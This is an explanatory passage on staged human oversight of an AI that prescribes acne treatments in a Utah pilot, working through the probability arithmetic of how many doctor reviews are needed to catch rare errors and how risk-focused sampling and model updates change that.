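Oversight can also loosen in stages as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the stages:

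| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Early on, the doctor can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it, but later reviews can only correct it afterward. That is more acceptable for a skin cream than for a drug that could kill an allergic patient. The short list of treatments is also a safeguard, and it works even when the doctor isn't paying attention.

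How much the reviews reveal depends on how rare the errors are. If each decision has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that *n* reviewed decisions include at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the AI is wrong once in 100 decisions, there is a 63% chance of at least one error in the first 100 patients and a 99% chance in the first 500, so these stages are good at exposing common mistakes. If it is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the chances are only 10% and 39%, and the doctor would more likely than not reach the 500th patient without encountering an error.

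For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error at that rate, the sample has to be large enough that:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

So the doctor would need to review about 3,000 decisions. After the first 500, reaching that total with a weekly sample of 50 would take another 50 weeks. This also assumes that the doctor recognises every error. A doctor who recognises half of them would need to review about 6,000 decisions, and one who recognises 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would need to review about 22,000. Planting errors in the sample would measure how many the doctor recognises, and so which of these figures is closest.

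A sample that concentrates on risky cases can be much smaller. *Human-controllable AI* proposes matching oversight to risk, with people watching high-risk uses as they happen, reviewing medium-risk ones regularly and keeping records of low-risk ones to examine later. Suppose the riskiest tenth of patients, such as those who take several other medicines, account for 80% of the errors. The error rate among them is then 0.001 × 0.80/0.10 = 0.8%, and about 370 reviews give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The doctor should still check some of the other patients, in case the errors are elsewhere.

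An update to the AI can make earlier reviews much less informative. If the company replaces the model after 2,000 clean reviews, those reviews are of a system no longer in use, and the doctor may have to go back to approving prescriptions in advance until the new model has its own record.
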